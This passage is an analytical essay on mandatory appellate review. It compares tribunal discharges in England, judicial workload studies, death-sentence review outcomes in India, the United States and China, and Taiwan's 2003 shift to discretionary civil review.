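England uses both routes. Detained patients can apply to a mental health tribunal, and some of those who do not are referred automatically by law. Comparing discharge rates between the two groups would test whether patients who do not apply have weaker cases. *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2023/24*, a report by the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health care in England, does not give separate figures for them. Overall, the tribunal discharged patients in 1,568 of 15,752 decisions about detention, or about 10%.

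The tribunal may also lead to discharges that it does not order itself. Hospital doctors discharged another 9,185 patients after an application but before the hearing, almost six times as many as the tribunal did. Many of these patients would have gone home anyway because they had recovered. But an approaching hearing also gives doctors a reason to ask whether a detention is still justified, and patients released for that reason are not counted in the tribunal's discharge rate.

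Early discharges also change which cases the tribunal hears. Among patients under restriction orders, whom a doctor cannot normally release without the government's consent, only 14 were discharged before a hearing, and the tribunal discharged 30% of those whose cases it decided. Among patients detained for treatment without such an order, doctors released 5,649 before a hearing, and the tribunal discharged 5%. The two groups differ in other ways, but this is what one would expect if doctors usually release the clearest cases before a hearing.

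Automatic review can also come too late to matter. In England, a community treatment order allows a patient to live outside hospital under conditions. If a doctor revokes the order, the patient returns to detention. Every revocation used to require a referral to the tribunal, but the government's 2025 Mental Health Bill dropped that requirement. In Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), the House of Lords heard that an independent review had found the safeguard ineffective, because patients had often gone back to the community, or into hospital under a different power, before the tribunal could hear their cases.

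The same bill made automatic referral more frequent for other patients. In a letter to members of parliament, the care minister Kinnock (2025) called it an important safeguard for people who lack the capacity to apply. He expected the tribunal to need 5,000 more sitting days a year, an increase of 51%, once all the reforms to it were in place, and he thought the reforms might modestly raise discharge rates. The changes to automatic referral were not due until 2030/31.

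More hearings should lead to more discharges, but the share of hearings that end in discharge could easily fall. If the reforms added 5,000 decisions and the tribunal discharged 5% of those patients, 250 more people would be discharged, but that share would drop from 10% to just under 9%.

### Do busy judges uphold by habit?

All this assumes that a reviewing body stays equally careful when it has more to review. Judges know that most appeals fail, so a judge with too many files might uphold a decision without looking hard for a mistake.

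Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found a good natural test in a surge of immigration cases that began to reach the American federal appeals courts in 2002. Two regional courts took most of the cases, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while the other courts had little extra work. Huang looked only at ordinary civil appeals, which had not caused the surge, and found that the two overloaded courts began to overturn fewer of the civil decisions.

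This matters for consistency as well as error. Two people could bring the same civil appeal under the same law and have different chances because one lived where the judges were busy. Huang calls these differences "silent splits" because no judge announces a disagreement.

If overwork makes judges uphold decisions, giving a court more judges should lead it to reverse more. Howell (2026) tested this prediction in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* Howell collected over 700,000 opinions that 24 state appeals courts issued between 1970 and 2024, used software to sort them into wins and losses, and recorded when legislatures created new judgeships. Howell then compared changes in a court's reversal rate after it gained judges with changes over the same years in courts that did not.

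The result was inconclusive. The text of the paper reports an increase of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate for each new judge, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 1.31. At that rate, six new judges would raise a typical reversal rate from 27% to 30%. The main results table prints a smaller estimate of about 0.3 points, and neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

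Several weaknesses in the data could have hidden a real effect. Only four courts gained four or more judges at once, two of them in 1974 and the others in 2021 and 2022. Howell also tried other definitions of a large expansion based on the number of new seats, and the estimates ranged from a fall of 8.7 points to a rise of 0.6. The software recorded a different outcome from a human reader in around 14 of 100 test cases. New judges may also have different views from their colleagues, so even a clear rise in reversals would not prove that the existing judges had been rushing.

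Howell also found that the fall in reversals appeared again in the official court records Huang had used, but not in the opinion database that supplied the state figures. If that database didn't show the effect of a 40% surge in work, it probably wouldn't show the effect of a few extra judges, so the inconclusive result is weak evidence that workload doesn't matter.

Neither Eisenberg and Miller nor Heise and colleagues found that state courts with more cases per judge reversed fewer decisions. But they compared different courts at one time, and busy courts differ from quiet ones in many other ways. Huang's finding is more convincing because Huang followed the same courts as their workload changed, although it comes from only two courts. It also doesn't show whether the overloaded judges missed mistakes or merely stopped interfering when either answer was reasonable.

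Mandatory review would add many cases at once, so a large enough effect of this kind could cancel its benefits. In the example of 1,000 decisions, full review corrects 120 errors because the reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes. If the extra work cut that to about 27%, they would correct only 40, the same number as the body that picked 100 cases. Upholding decisions unread would also be harder to notice under full review, because a reviewer who did so in all 1,000 cases would be right 850 times, while one who did so in the 100 chosen cases would be wrong in half of them.

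## How often mandatory review overturns death sentences in India and the United States

India's High Courts review every death sentence that a trial court passes, and between 2016 and 2025 they upheld about one in ten. American courts overturned more than half of the death sentences that came before them between 1973 and 1995. Many capital trials go wrong, but these figures don't prove that most do, because they include a great many prisoners whose guilt the higher court never doubted.

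### What an Indian High Court can do

LawX's *Section 409 of The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (2023) sets out the High Court's powers once a death sentence reaches it. The court may confirm the sentence, replace it with another, convict the prisoner of a different offence, order a new trial, or acquit. It cannot confirm the sentence until the time for an appeal has run out or, if the prisoner has appealed, it has dealt with that appeal.

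Indian statistics do not separate mandatory references from appeals because judges can decide both in a single judgment, as Justice Choubey (2026) did for the Madhya Pradesh High Court in a case from Bhopal.

### The fate of 1,085 death sentences

The most complete figures come from the Square Circle Clinic (formerly Project 39A), a research group at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad. According to Bar and Bench's *High Courts have confirmed only 10% of death sentences since 2016*, the clinic found that India's High Courts decided 1,085 death sentences in ten years. They confirmed 106 (9.77%) and commuted 515 (47.46%) to lighter sentences, while 34.65% ended in acquittal.

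The lighter sentences varied widely. Supreme Court Observer's *What Supreme Court acquittals reveal about the death penalty in India* reports that 303 of the 515 prisoners received terms without *remission*, the early release that people serving life sentences in India can normally hope for.

| Outcome in the High Court | Death sentences | Share of 1,085 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 106 | 9.8% |
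| Replaced by prison without remission | 303 | 27.9% |
| Replaced by another sentence | 212 | 19.5% |
| Acquittal | 326 or 376 | 30.0% or 34.7% |
| Other, mainly retrials and prisoners who died | 138 or 88 | 12.7% or 8.1% |

Published accounts disagree about the acquittals. The Wire quotes the clinic's own sentence, which gives 326 people in 191 cases and puts that at 34.65%. But 326 is only 30% of 1,085. The percentage fits 376, the number in Bar and Bench. Elsewhere the clinic says that the High Courts and the Supreme Court together acquitted 364 people, which is 326 plus the Supreme Court's 38, so 326 is probably the right number of people and the percentage may be a slip. (Some prisoners receive more than one death sentence, but probably too few to explain a gap of 50. Bakshi (2026), in *Acquittal Rate Of HCs In Death Penalty Case Four Times Confirmation Rate*, reports that trial courts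 passed 1,310 death sentences on 1,279 people during the decade.)

A narrower count includes only death sentences imposed since the start of 2016. The High Courts had decided 842 of these 1,310 sentences by the end of 2025. Deccan Herald's *High courts upheld only 8% of death sentences* reports 70 confirmations (8.3%) and 258 acquittals (30.6%), while the Supreme Court Observer gives 285 acquittals (33.8%). In every count, between 30% and 35% of the decided sentences ended in acquittal.

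The 1,085 death sentences came from 647 cases, and acquittals occurred in 191 of those cases, which is also about 30%. The acquittal rate therefore was not produced by a few botched trials that each condemned several people.

The High Courts now confirm a smaller share of death sentences than they used to. The wide count includes 243 older sentences that the narrow one leaves out, and the courts confirmed 36 of these, or 15%. Bar and Bench reports that the share confirmed each year fell from 14.2% in 2016 to 7.6% in 2025. In August 2026, *9 Death Penalties Commuted, 2 Acquittals* (Prasad and Agrawal, 2026) reported that the Rajasthan High Court at Jodhpur had cleared all its pending references, with nine commutations and two acquittals.

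### Three rounds of review in the United States

Most American states with the death penalty send each death sentence to the state's highest court, whether or not the prisoner asks. In this stage, called the direct appeal, the judges work from the trial record. A prisoner who loses can seek two further reviews himself. In state post-conviction proceedings, he can raise matters outside the record, such as evidence his lawyer never looked for. He can then seek habeas corpus in federal court, which decides whether the state is holding him lawfully.

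Liebman and colleagues followed death sentences through all three rounds of review between 1973 and 1995. State courts overturned 41% on direct appeal and 47% including post-conviction proceedings. Federal courts then overturned 40% of the surviving sentences they reviewed. The overall reversal rate in the study was 68%.

The political scientists Barry Latzer and James Cauthen recalculated the share of death sentences overturned as 52%, or 2,370 of the 4,578 that went through direct appeal. Their figure is lower than the study's because it treats unfinished cases differently. The study's percentages imply that federal courts had reviewed only about 600 of the roughly 2,450 sentences that state courts had upheld. Latzer and Cauthen counted the other 1,850 as upheld, while the study's figure assumes that federal courts would overturn 40% of them.

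| What the count includes | Sentences overturned | Share of 4,578 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal only | about 1,880 | 41% |
| Both state stages | about 2,130 | 47% |
| All stages, with unfinished cases treated as upheld | 2,370 | 52% |
| All stages, with unfinished cases failing at the federal rate | about 3,110 | 68% |

The 52% figure almost certainly underestimates how many sentences would eventually be overturned. The 68% figure is a better forecast if the first sentences to reach the federal courts were typical of the rest, which is hard to know. The first row is the most useful for judging mandatory review because only the direct appeal was automatic. Direct appeal produced about four-fifths of all the reversals.

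These figures are all historical. The 40% in particular may be a poor guide to American courts now, because Congress sharply limited federal review of state convictions in 1996.

Reversal rates were high almost everywhere. Three-fifths of the states that passed death sentences had overall rates of 70% or more, calculated the same way as the 68% figure. In 2004, the statistician Andrew Gelman and three colleagues, including Liebman and West, used the same records to study where reversals were most common. Rates were higher in states that used the death penalty more often, and in states that caught and imprisoned fewer violent offenders. One plausible reason is that prosecutors who seek death in many murder cases will include weaker ones. If so, a state could reduce its errors by passing fewer death sentences, without changing how it reviews them.

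### Errors, or a different view of punishment?

In September 2026 the Supreme Court of India commuted the death sentence of a man who had raped and strangled his six-year-old stepdaughter. The Madhya Pradesh High Court had confirmed the sentence in 2019. *Reformation Over Retribution* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the judges had no doubt of his guilt but substituted prison for the rest of his life, without remission, because the state had not ruled out that he might reform.

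A count of reversals includes the stepfather's case alongside the acquittal of an innocent man. Judges also differ over such cases. Two weeks later, Justice Dipankar Datta of the same court blamed high crime on commuting death sentences, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Forgiving nature of Supreme Court has to end’* (2026). The stepfather's appeal might have failed if Justice Datta had been on the panel.

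However, commutations can correct errors as well as reflect differences of opinion between judges. Indian law reserves death for the "rarest of rare" cases, in which life imprisonment is plainly inadequate, and a trial judge must learn something about the prisoner to apply that test. Trial judges sometimes skip that step. Hindustan Times' *Capital punishment only possible if reformation of convict is ruled out* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court criticised a trial court for passing a death sentence on the day of conviction, with no separate hearing on punishment. Omitting that hearing is an error even if another judge would have chosen death after a proper one.

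Acquittals are stronger evidence of error. An acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove its case, so some of the 326 may have been guilty, but a conviction without proof is still wrong by the standard trial courts must apply. Even if the High Courts were mistaken in one acquittal out of five, trial courts would still have wrongly sentenced about 260 people to death, or 24% of the total.

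The American reversals are harder to interpret because American courts usually order a retrial, whereas an Indian High Court might acquit. Liebman and colleagues found that, among prisoners whose death sentences were overturned in state post-conviction proceedings, 82% received less than death at the retrial and 7% were innocent of the capital crime, so most of these errors affected the punishment.

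Some American reversals had little to do with the trial judge. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down laws that made death the automatic penalty for certain murders, and courts overturned sentences passed under those laws even when the trial had been careful. That ruling can't explain most of the reversals, since courts found serious flaws in more than half of the cases they reviewed in 17 of the study's last 19 years. Liebman and colleagues also point out that nearly all the state judges depended on voters to keep their jobs. These judges had little to gain from showing mercy to murderers, so it is more likely that they reversed sentences because they saw something wrong.

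### What the first review missed

Nearly 500 of the American reversals, about a fifth, came in later proceedings, after the direct appeal had failed. Prisoners had to start these proceedings themselves, so mandatory review alone would have left their sentences in place.

The faults that post-conviction courts found explain part of this. The most common were defence lawyers who had not looked for important evidence, and police or prosecutors who had hidden such evidence. A court that reads only the trial record can check whether the judge handled the evidence properly, but it cannot detect either fault, because the missing evidence was never produced at trial.

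Courts sometimes fail to read evidence that is available to them. The High Court in Patna confirmed Munna Pandey's death sentence, but the Supreme Court of India sent for the police papers and found that the main witnesses had changed their story. They had told the police that a different man invited the murdered girl to watch television, and that her sister saw this man locking up when she came looking for the girl. At trial, they testified against Pandey. The prosecutor did not mention the change, and the judges in the trial court and the High Court did not check the police papers.

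In another case, the High Court's mandatory review missed problems with the evidence. Deccan Herald's *'Case based on circumstantial evidence'* describes two men whom a court in Uttarakhand convicted in 2014 of raping and murdering a woman who had gone to the forest to graze goats. The High Court upheld their death sentences in 2018, but the Supreme Court acquitted them in May 2026. The prosecution had never called the victim's granddaughter, who was in the forest that day, and nobody had tested the bloodstains for the men's DNA. A medical examination had found that one of the men was physically incapable of intercourse.

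The Deccan Herald reports that, of the 70 new death sentences High Courts confirmed between 2016 and 2025, the Supreme Court had decided 38 and upheld none. That is a surprising record for a safeguard, though the figure again combines mistakes about guilt with disagreements about punishment. Over the decade, the Supreme Court decided 153 death sentences, including older ones. It acquitted in 38 cases, commuted 71 and confirmed 19, and it has confirmed none since 2023. Because the Court has almost stopped approving death sentences, it will overturn careful High Court confirmations as well as careless ones.

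Bakshi reports that the Supreme Court also reconsidered 21 cases in which it had itself confirmed a death sentence, and set the confirmation aside in 15. These cases had arguable grounds for reconsideration, so the share set aside is higher than it would be across all the death sentences the court confirmed. Still, the reversals are a reason to be careful about using the final court's decisions as the standard for judging lower courts.

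### Whether trial judges learned

In India, fewer of trial judges' death sentences have survived review as the years have passed. This suggests that the judges aren't learning from being overturned, but it isn't conclusive, because the High Courts may have become stricter while trials stayed the same or even improved.

A rule with definite steps makes a better test. In *Manoj v. State of Madhya Pradesh* (2022), the Supreme Court told trial courts what they must consider before passing a death sentence, including a probation officer's report, a prison report and a psychological evaluation. The Supreme Court Observer reports that trial courts broke the rule in at least 208 of the 265 capital cases they decided afterwards, or 78.5%. Bar and Bench puts the rate at 96.29%, which is 208 out of 216, so the clinic probably could not check the other 49 cases. The 2025 figures fit the same explanation,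 with breaches in 79 of 94 cases, of which the clinic could apparently check only 83.

Three years after a clear instruction, very few trial judges were following it, even though the High Courts were setting aside about nine death sentences in ten. Trial judges did pass fewer death sentences. Project 39A's *Annual Statistics* counted 165 in 2022, the most in any year since 2000, and trial courts sentenced 128 people to death in 2025. But the yearly number has ranged from 76 to 166 over the past decade, so the fall may be ordinary variation.

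Slow feedback could be part of the problem. A High Court takes almost three years on average to decide a reference, and by then the trial judge may have moved to another post. Some judges may also take less care because they expect the High Court to check their work. Experiments on shared responsibility have tested this possibility. Other judges lack the means to comply, as the Supreme Court has now partly acknowledged.

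In April 2026, in *Aman Singh*, the court ordered trial judges to obtain reports on the prisoner and the crime after every conviction that could lead to a death sentence. The Indian Express' *Courts must call reports on mitigating factors in potential death penalty cases* quotes the court's complaint that such material often first reached judges at the Supreme Court. The order also gave every prisoner in a death reference a team of three experienced lawyers, even those who had hired their own.

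By October the court had withdrawn part of this. Hindustan Times' *SC rolls back blanket rule on death-penalty reports* explains that the national legal aid authority had warned that trial courts might lack the resources, and that in many of these cases the judge was not considering a death sentence anyway. High Courts must still obtain the reports when a death reference arrives without them. The compromise saves a lot of unnecessary paperwork, but it also means that a trial judge can skip the reports knowing that the High Court will have to obtain them.

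India's death row could have grown as it did even if every trial judge had become more careful. It held 400 people in 2016 and 574 at the end of 2025, an increase of 174. Over the decade, trial courts passed 225 more death sentences than the High Courts decided, and that backlog is larger than the whole increase.

### Years of waiting

Bakshi reports that Indian High Courts took an average of 2.91 years to complete mandatory review of a death sentence, with individual cases ranging from 28 days to 14.62 years. The ten-year figures on outcomes therefore miss some of the slowest cases, which are still pending.

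Prisoners whom the High Court fails to help wait much longer. Those the Supreme Court acquitted had spent an average of eight years on death row according to Bakshi, or 9.42 according to Bar and Bench, and one had spent more than 20. The automatic stage probably accounts for less than half of this time, and most of the rest results from the first review's mistakes. In Pandey's case, for example, the Patna judges did not read the police papers, so he had to wait for the Supreme Court to read them.

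American prisoners waited an average of nine years between sentence and execution, and 10.6 by the end of the period that Liebman and colleagues studied. They attribute the delay to errors that took three rounds of review to find. If states had carried out every death sentence soon after the direct appeal, nearly 500 people could have been executed before later courts overturned their sentences. Critics of slow appeals could reply that many of the years of waiting went on cases that courts eventually upheld.

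An Indian prisoner who loses in every court can still ask the President for mercy. The President granted five petitions in the decade, each from someone who had spent more than 15 years on death row, and rejected 19. Four of the 19 rejected prisoners were executed, and courts later gave the other 15 some form of relief.

### The sentence just below death

When an Indian High Court commutes a death sentence, it often imposes the harshest penalty that does not trigger mandatory review. A prisoner serving an ordinary life sentence in India may be released after about 14 to 16 years, but higher courts can rule out release for a fixed term of 20 to 60 years or for the rest of the prisoner's life. The High Courts did so in 303 of their 515 commutations and the Supreme Court in 44 of its 71. Of the 1,085 death sentences in the table of High Court outcomes, 409 (38%) ended in either confirmation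 or prison without remission.

Judges seldom explain how they choose these prison terms. Bhatnagar (2026), in *Death Penalty in India and The Perils of Sentencing Exceptionalism*, describes a case in which India's Supreme Court imposed 25 years without remission on a young man with an intellectual disability, no criminal record and a good report from prison. The judges mentioned all of this but did not explain why they ruled out earlier release. Bhatnagar, who works at the Square Circle Clinic, argues that the safeguards developed for the death penalty should also cover these sentences.

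The model of a judge who stops just short of the threshold was developed for trial judges. Here the High Court, the reviewing body, imposes a sentence just below the threshold and is the first court to consider that sentence. The law requires confirmation only for death sentences. A prisoner whose sentence the High Court changes to 30 years without remission must ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, which it may refuse.

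## What followed when the rule changed in China and Taiwan

India and most American death penalty states had mandatory review throughout the years researchers studied, so their counts cannot show what would have happened without it. China and Taiwan, however, each changed the rule. In the early 1980s China's highest court handed the final review of many death sentences to provincial courts, and it resumed that review on 1 January 2007. Taiwan made the opposite change in 2003, when it let its Supreme Court choose which civil appeals to hear.

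### A temporary measure in China

China's first criminal codes after Mao, in force from January 1980, required the Supreme People's Court in Beijing to review every death sentence. The requirement lasted a few months. Crime had risen sharply, and the court lacked the resources to review all the resulting death sentences, according to *Kill Fewer, Kill Carefully* (Minas, 2009). The legislature let it delegate review in cases of murder, robbery, rape and arson to the provincial high courts, first until the end of 1980, then until the end of 1983, and finally indefinitely. The last extension came during a "strike hard" campaign against crime, in which China executed an estimated 5,000 people in three months. Gao Mingxuan, a law professor in Beijing, later said nobody had expected a one-year measure to last more than twenty years.

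In 1996 the legislature revised the code and again assigned every death sentence to the Supreme People's Court. The court responded in 1997 with an order that kept the provincial courts in charge. For another nine years, therefore, the written law required the highest court to review every death sentence, but in practice it did not.

Provincial review still existed, but the court that gave final approval was often the one that had just rejected the prisoner's appeal. Hebei's high court upheld Nie Shubin's death sentence for murder on 25 April 1995 and finished its final review two days later, according to *Problems remain in China's death penalty* (Death Penalty News, 2017). Ten years after Nie's execution, another man confessed to the killing, and a retrial cleared Nie in 2016. In another case, a court convicted She Xianglin of murdering his wife, who was still alive. *Leniency and Severity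 in China's Death Penalty Debate* (Lewis, 2011) links these two scandals with the return of review to Beijing.

Cases were already being reviewed before 2007. The reform that year added a separate reviewer, further from the local police and judges, after the provincial high court had finished.

### How the court reviews a sentence

A death penalty case starts in an intermediate court, and the provincial high court hears any appeal. If the sentence stands, the case goes to the Supreme People's Court in Beijing whether or not the prisoner appealed. To handle the work, the court increased its criminal divisions from two to five and hired hundreds of people.

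In 2014 Dui Hua, a human rights group based in San Francisco, summarised a Chinese newspaper's account of the process. Each case goes to three judges. One takes charge, studies the file and writes a detailed report. The other two then read the file and write their own reports before all three meet to decide. If they favour execution, the court's president has to sign. Since a change of law in 2012, the judges have also had to interview the prisoner, though they can do this by video link in simple cases.

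The judges can look beyond the file, which gives them a chance to find hidden or neglected evidence. American judges on direct appeal do not have that chance when they work only from the trial record. A court official told the newspaper that 39% of the cases sent for review in 2013 had needed further investigation.

Under rules it issued in 2007, the court approves a sentence if the facts, the law, the punishment and the procedure were all correct. If the facts are unclear or the evidence is too weak, it must quash the sentence and return the case for retrial. It seldom substitutes a lighter sentence itself. Minas quotes Amnesty International's objection that the rules set no limit on retrials, so a prisoner could face the threat of execution repeatedly.

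### The official results

The court rejected 15% of the death sentences it reviewed in 2007, one of its senior judges said in a report cited by JURIST's *China high court overturned 15 percent of death sentences in 2007*. Taipei Times reported in 2008 that the court again rejected 15% in the first half of that year, mostly because the evidence was lacking or the sentence was "inappropriate". Chinese courts passed about 30% fewer death sentences in 2007 than in 2006, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua, reproduced in Hands Off Cain's *China Sees 30% Drop in Death Penalty* (2008). A judge from the city of Liaocheng put the fall there at up to 40%.

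In 2007, for the first time, suspended death sentences outnumbered those for immediate execution. A suspended sentence gives the prisoner a two-year reprieve. If he commits no further intentional crime in that time, the courts almost always reduce the sentence to imprisonment.

The 15% is the most useful of these figures, because provincial courts had already let all of those sentences stand. Jiang Xingchang, a vice president of the Supreme People's Court, said that the provinces would have authorised the executions under the old rule (quoted in Death Penalty Information Center, 2007). But a rejection usually leads to a retrial, which can end in another death sentence, so fewer than 15% may have escaped execution for good. The figure also combines prisoners whose guilt was in doubt with prisoners who were guilty but did not, in the court's view, deserve to die.

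### Sentences corrected and sentences never passed

The reform could have reduced executions through correction, with the Supreme People's Court rejecting death sentences that lower courts had passed, or through anticipation, with lower courts passing fewer death sentences because they expected the review. Shavell's model of the threat of appeal predicts anticipation. Lewis thought both effects probably occurred in China but were hard to separate.

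The official percentages allow a rough calculation. Minas reports that Dui Hua estimated a fall in executions of 25% to 30% in 2007, while the court put it at 33%. The calculation assumes that 100 death sentences in 2006 led to 100 executions, and that every sentence the court approved in 2007 led to an execution that year.

| Fall in executions | Sentences reaching the court in 2007 | Rejected by the court | Sentences that no longer reached it |
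|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88 | 13 | 12 |
| 30% | 82 | 12 | 18 |
| 33% | 79 | 12 | 21 |

On these assumptions, lower courts produced between half and two-thirds of the decline before any case reached Beijing, so a count of reversals would not include that share.

However, some of the fall may simply be delay. A new stage of review keeps prisoners alive while they wait, even if the court goes on to approve every sentence. In a sample of decisions from 2015 to 2019, Dui Hua found an average wait of 190 days. A wait that long in 2007 would have pushed about half of the year's executions into 2008. Minas cites a state newspaper report from March 2007 in which an anonymous judge said the court had approved only four death sentences since January, a tiny number for a country that executed thousands of people a year. (Amnesty International found at least 13 other people whom the authorities had executed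 in those weeks without the court's approval, so the new rule was not watertight either.)

Death sentences passed at trial are a better measure of how courts anticipated the review, because a later wait for review cannot affect them. State media reported that these sentences fell by about 10% in the first five months of 2007, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. If the figure is right, this was a real change, but only a third of the headline drop.

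The prospect of review does not always improve a trial judge's decisions. A judge who expects scrutiny may test the evidence harder and acquit an innocent defendant, or may still convict but suspend the death sentence. Under Chinese law, a suspended death sentence needs only a provincial high court's approval, so it falls just short of requiring review in Beijing. An innocent defendant who receives one therefore misses the review most likely to discover the mistake. The rise in suspended sentences in 2007 is consistent with either response.

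### What else could explain the fall

Nobody outside the government can check these figures, because China treats the number of executions as a state secret. The court published percentages without the totals. Amnesty International's count fell from an estimated 1,010 executions in 2006 to at least 470 in 2007, but the group warned that the true number was higher. The drop may also partly reflect less reporting.

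The decline also began before the reform took effect in 2007, with death sentences in 2006 already at their lowest for nearly a decade. Judges may have been adjusting in advance, since CECC's *Chinese Expert* (2004) relayed a newspaper report in November 2004 that the court had decided to take back its power. If so, comparing 2007 with 2006 understates the reform's effect. But CECC's *Supreme People's Court Calls for Hearings in Death Penalty Appeals* describes an instruction from the court that provincial high courts hold hearings in death sentence appeals from 2006, and those hearings could have reduced death sentences even without central review.

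Government policy also favoured fewer executions. In March 2007 the court, the prosecution service and two ministries issued a joint notice that China should keep the death penalty but gradually use it less. According to Trevaskes (2013), in *China's Death Penalty*, the court also began using directives and model cases to steer judges towards suspended sentences in some homicide cases. A judge who followed this guidance would have passed fewer sentences of immediate execution even if the provinces had kept the final review.

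The causation may even be reversed, with China centralising review because it is ready to execute fewer people. Minas quotes a Chinese author, Xiao Shengxi, who wrote in 1989 that the highest court generally keeps the power of review when crime is low, and that the provinces should have it when crime and death sentences increase.

Comparing murder cases with corruption cases could help separate the effect of review from that of the general policy of leniency. When the legislature extended the delegation in 1981, it left death sentences for corruption with the Supreme People's Court. If that division lasted until 2007, the reform changed the review of murder cases but not of corruption cases, while the leniency policy applied to both. A larger fall in death sentences for murder would then suggest that review was the cause. The government has the records needed to check this but keeps them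 secret.

There is therefore stronger evidence that review corrected lower courts' decisions than that it deterred judges from passing death sentences. The court clearly stopped some executions that provincial courts had approved, but the number of death sentences judges avoided because they expected review is a guess. The table's figures are best read as an upper range.

### One court, but one standard?

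The reformers also wanted consistency. Minas cites a state magazine, which explained that the change would avoid having too many reviewers apply different criteria. A single court replaced the many provincial ones, but it divides most of its work among its five divisions by region. Cases from Yunnan and Guangdong therefore go mostly to different judges, so regional differences could persist within the court. In December 2008, nearly two years after the reform, the court confirmed that it would write a guideline to unify standards for five kinds of capital crime.

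*Death Sentence Review by the Supreme People's Court in China* (Xiong, Liu and Liang, 2022) analysed 650 review decisions from the official website China Judgments Online. The court tended to reject a death sentence if the killing arose from marital or domestic violence, if the offender showed remorse or the victim's family forgave him, or if the crime was not heinous enough. It tended to approve the sentence if the crime involved several victims, a weapon, particular brutality or a large weight of drugs, or if the offender played a leading role in a violent crime.

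But the approved cases included people who had killed one person in a domestic or marital dispute, had no criminal record, or had killed in the heat of passion. Some approved drug cases involved couriers or low-purity drugs. Much the same features led the court to spare others. Approving executions for the domestic killings also fits poorly with the court's practice as the 2014 newspaper account describes it, since the court usually waives execution for a single killing that grew out of a family dispute. Xiong and colleagues question whether the court applies a consistent standard.

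Some of the mismatches may reflect differences between killings that the judges saw in the full file but that the short written decisions leave out. The 650 decisions all date from 2007 or later, so they cannot show whether provincial review was worse.

The larger problem is that the court chooses what to publish. For 2015 to 2019, Dui Hua knew of 1,247 first trials involving the death penalty but only 261 reviews. The website removed review decisions in 2021 and restored them the next year, and it rarely carried rejections. With so few rejections published, nobody can estimate how often the court treats similar cases differently. Still, researchers found mismatches among the published decisions, which is telling because a court hiding its embarrassing decisions would presumably hide the inconsistent ones first.

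### What later decisions add

By 2014 the court was rejecting roughly 10% of death sentences a year, according to the newspaper account. The decline from 15% could mean that lower courts had become more careful or that the reviewers had become less strict.

In February 2024, a month after a United Nations review of China's human rights record, the website posted 86 decisions from 2022 and 2023 about 93 people. The court had approved 77 of the death sentences and rejected 16, or 17%. Dui Hua had found only four rejections from 2018 to 2021, and it suspects that the court selected the new batch to look careful. None of the cases involved Uyghurs or foreigners. The 17% rejection rate is therefore not comparable with the official rate of 15%.

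The reasons Dui Hua lists for the 16 rejections all concern punishment, not doubt about guilt. It reports that five of the seven people spared in murder cases had compensated the victim's family, received its forgiveness, or both. Seven of the nine spared in drug cases had played a lesser part in the crime. If forgiveness can depend on payment, two people who committed the same crime may get different outcomes because one of them has money.

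These reviews took 461 days on average, more than twice as long as in the earlier sample. A law in force since January 2022 extended legal aid to the review stage, and 54 of the 93 prisoners had a lawyer, but having one made no obvious difference to the results. China seems unlikely to publish fuller figures soon. Smith, Robertson and Trevaskes (2022), in *(Not) Talking about Capital Punishment in the Xi Jinping Era*, searched 680 speeches by China's leader and found no mention of the death penalty.

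### Taiwan's court keeps its old habits

Taiwan has much better records, but they cover less serious cases. In January 2003 its legislature passed 286 changes to the civil procedure code, including a requirement of permission for appeals to the Supreme Court, as TIPLO's *Major reform on Code of Civil Procedure* (2003) reported. The court had been obliged to hear civil appeals, but it could now decline any that did not raise an important legal question or allege one of a few serious procedural errors. The legislature wanted the court to spend less time correcting mistakes and more time developing the law.

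*The effect of rules shifting supreme court jurisdiction from mandatory to discretionary* (Eisenberg and Huang, 2012) examined appeals that the court completed between 1996 and 2008, before and after the change. It concluded that the court continued to correct errors much as before. According to *Party Capability versus Court Preference* (Chen, Huang and Lin, 2014), the share of all appellants who won stayed around 30% throughout.

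Chen and colleagues examined 2,396 civil appeals from 2008 and 2009. The court dismissed 1,468 of them (61%) on procedural grounds, upheld the lower court in 273 and reversed it in 655. Appellants therefore won 27% of all their appeals. That is much closer to Israel's rate for civil appeals as of right (33%) than to its rate for requests for permission (11%), so Taiwan's court was still behaving much like one that had to hear every appeal. Counting only the cases that the court considered in full, appellants won 71%, which looks like the record of a court that picks its cases.

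Many rules changed at once, so another amendment could have cancelled the effect of this one. Eisenberg and Huang's simpler explanation is that judges kept their working habits and their idea of the court's purpose. The legal scholar 許 likewise finds, in *A Comparative Study on Discretionary Review in Civil Procedure*, that the judges still put correct judgments and relief for the parties ahead of unifying the law.

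Eisenberg and Huang also warn that a high court with too many cases may not carry out the review that a statute requires. The Taiwanese court controlled its workload mainly through a rule that an appeal must specify how the judgment broke the law. Judges can apply such a rule strictly when they are busy. If they dismiss an appeal because the brief is badly written, it still counts as an appeal received, although nobody has checked whether the judgment was right.

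Chen and colleagues found that the court strongly favoured government bodies when it decided which appeals to dismiss, even after allowing for the quality of their lawyers. They suggest that the judges, who are career officials, saw themselves as part of the government.

The 2003 reform did not cover criminal cases. Two decades later, the Taipei Times (2023) published a commentary supporting a draft that would add discretionary review to criminal appeals. Taiwan's experience is therefore weak evidence about what happens to grave criminal cases when a court gains the power to refuse them.

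Workload was also a problem for China's highest court in reviewing death sentences. The 1996 Criminal Procedure Law required the court to review all of them, but the court left this work to the provinces until 2007. By then it had three more criminal divisions and hundreds of new staff, which may have mattered as much as the change in the law.

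## Whether mandatory review has made death sentences consistent

Researchers found mismatches among 650 Chinese review decisions, but they had only the cases that the court chose to publish. After 1976, many American states addressed inconsistency directly by requiring their highest court to compare each death sentence with the outcomes of similar cases. The court had to set the sentence aside if people who had committed much the same crime usually went to prison. Lawyers call this *comparative proportionality review*. Courts in Georgia, South Carolina and Maryland carried out more than 170 of these reviews in the periods researchers have studied. They struck down two sentences, neither of them because death was rare in similar cases.

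### How the comparison works

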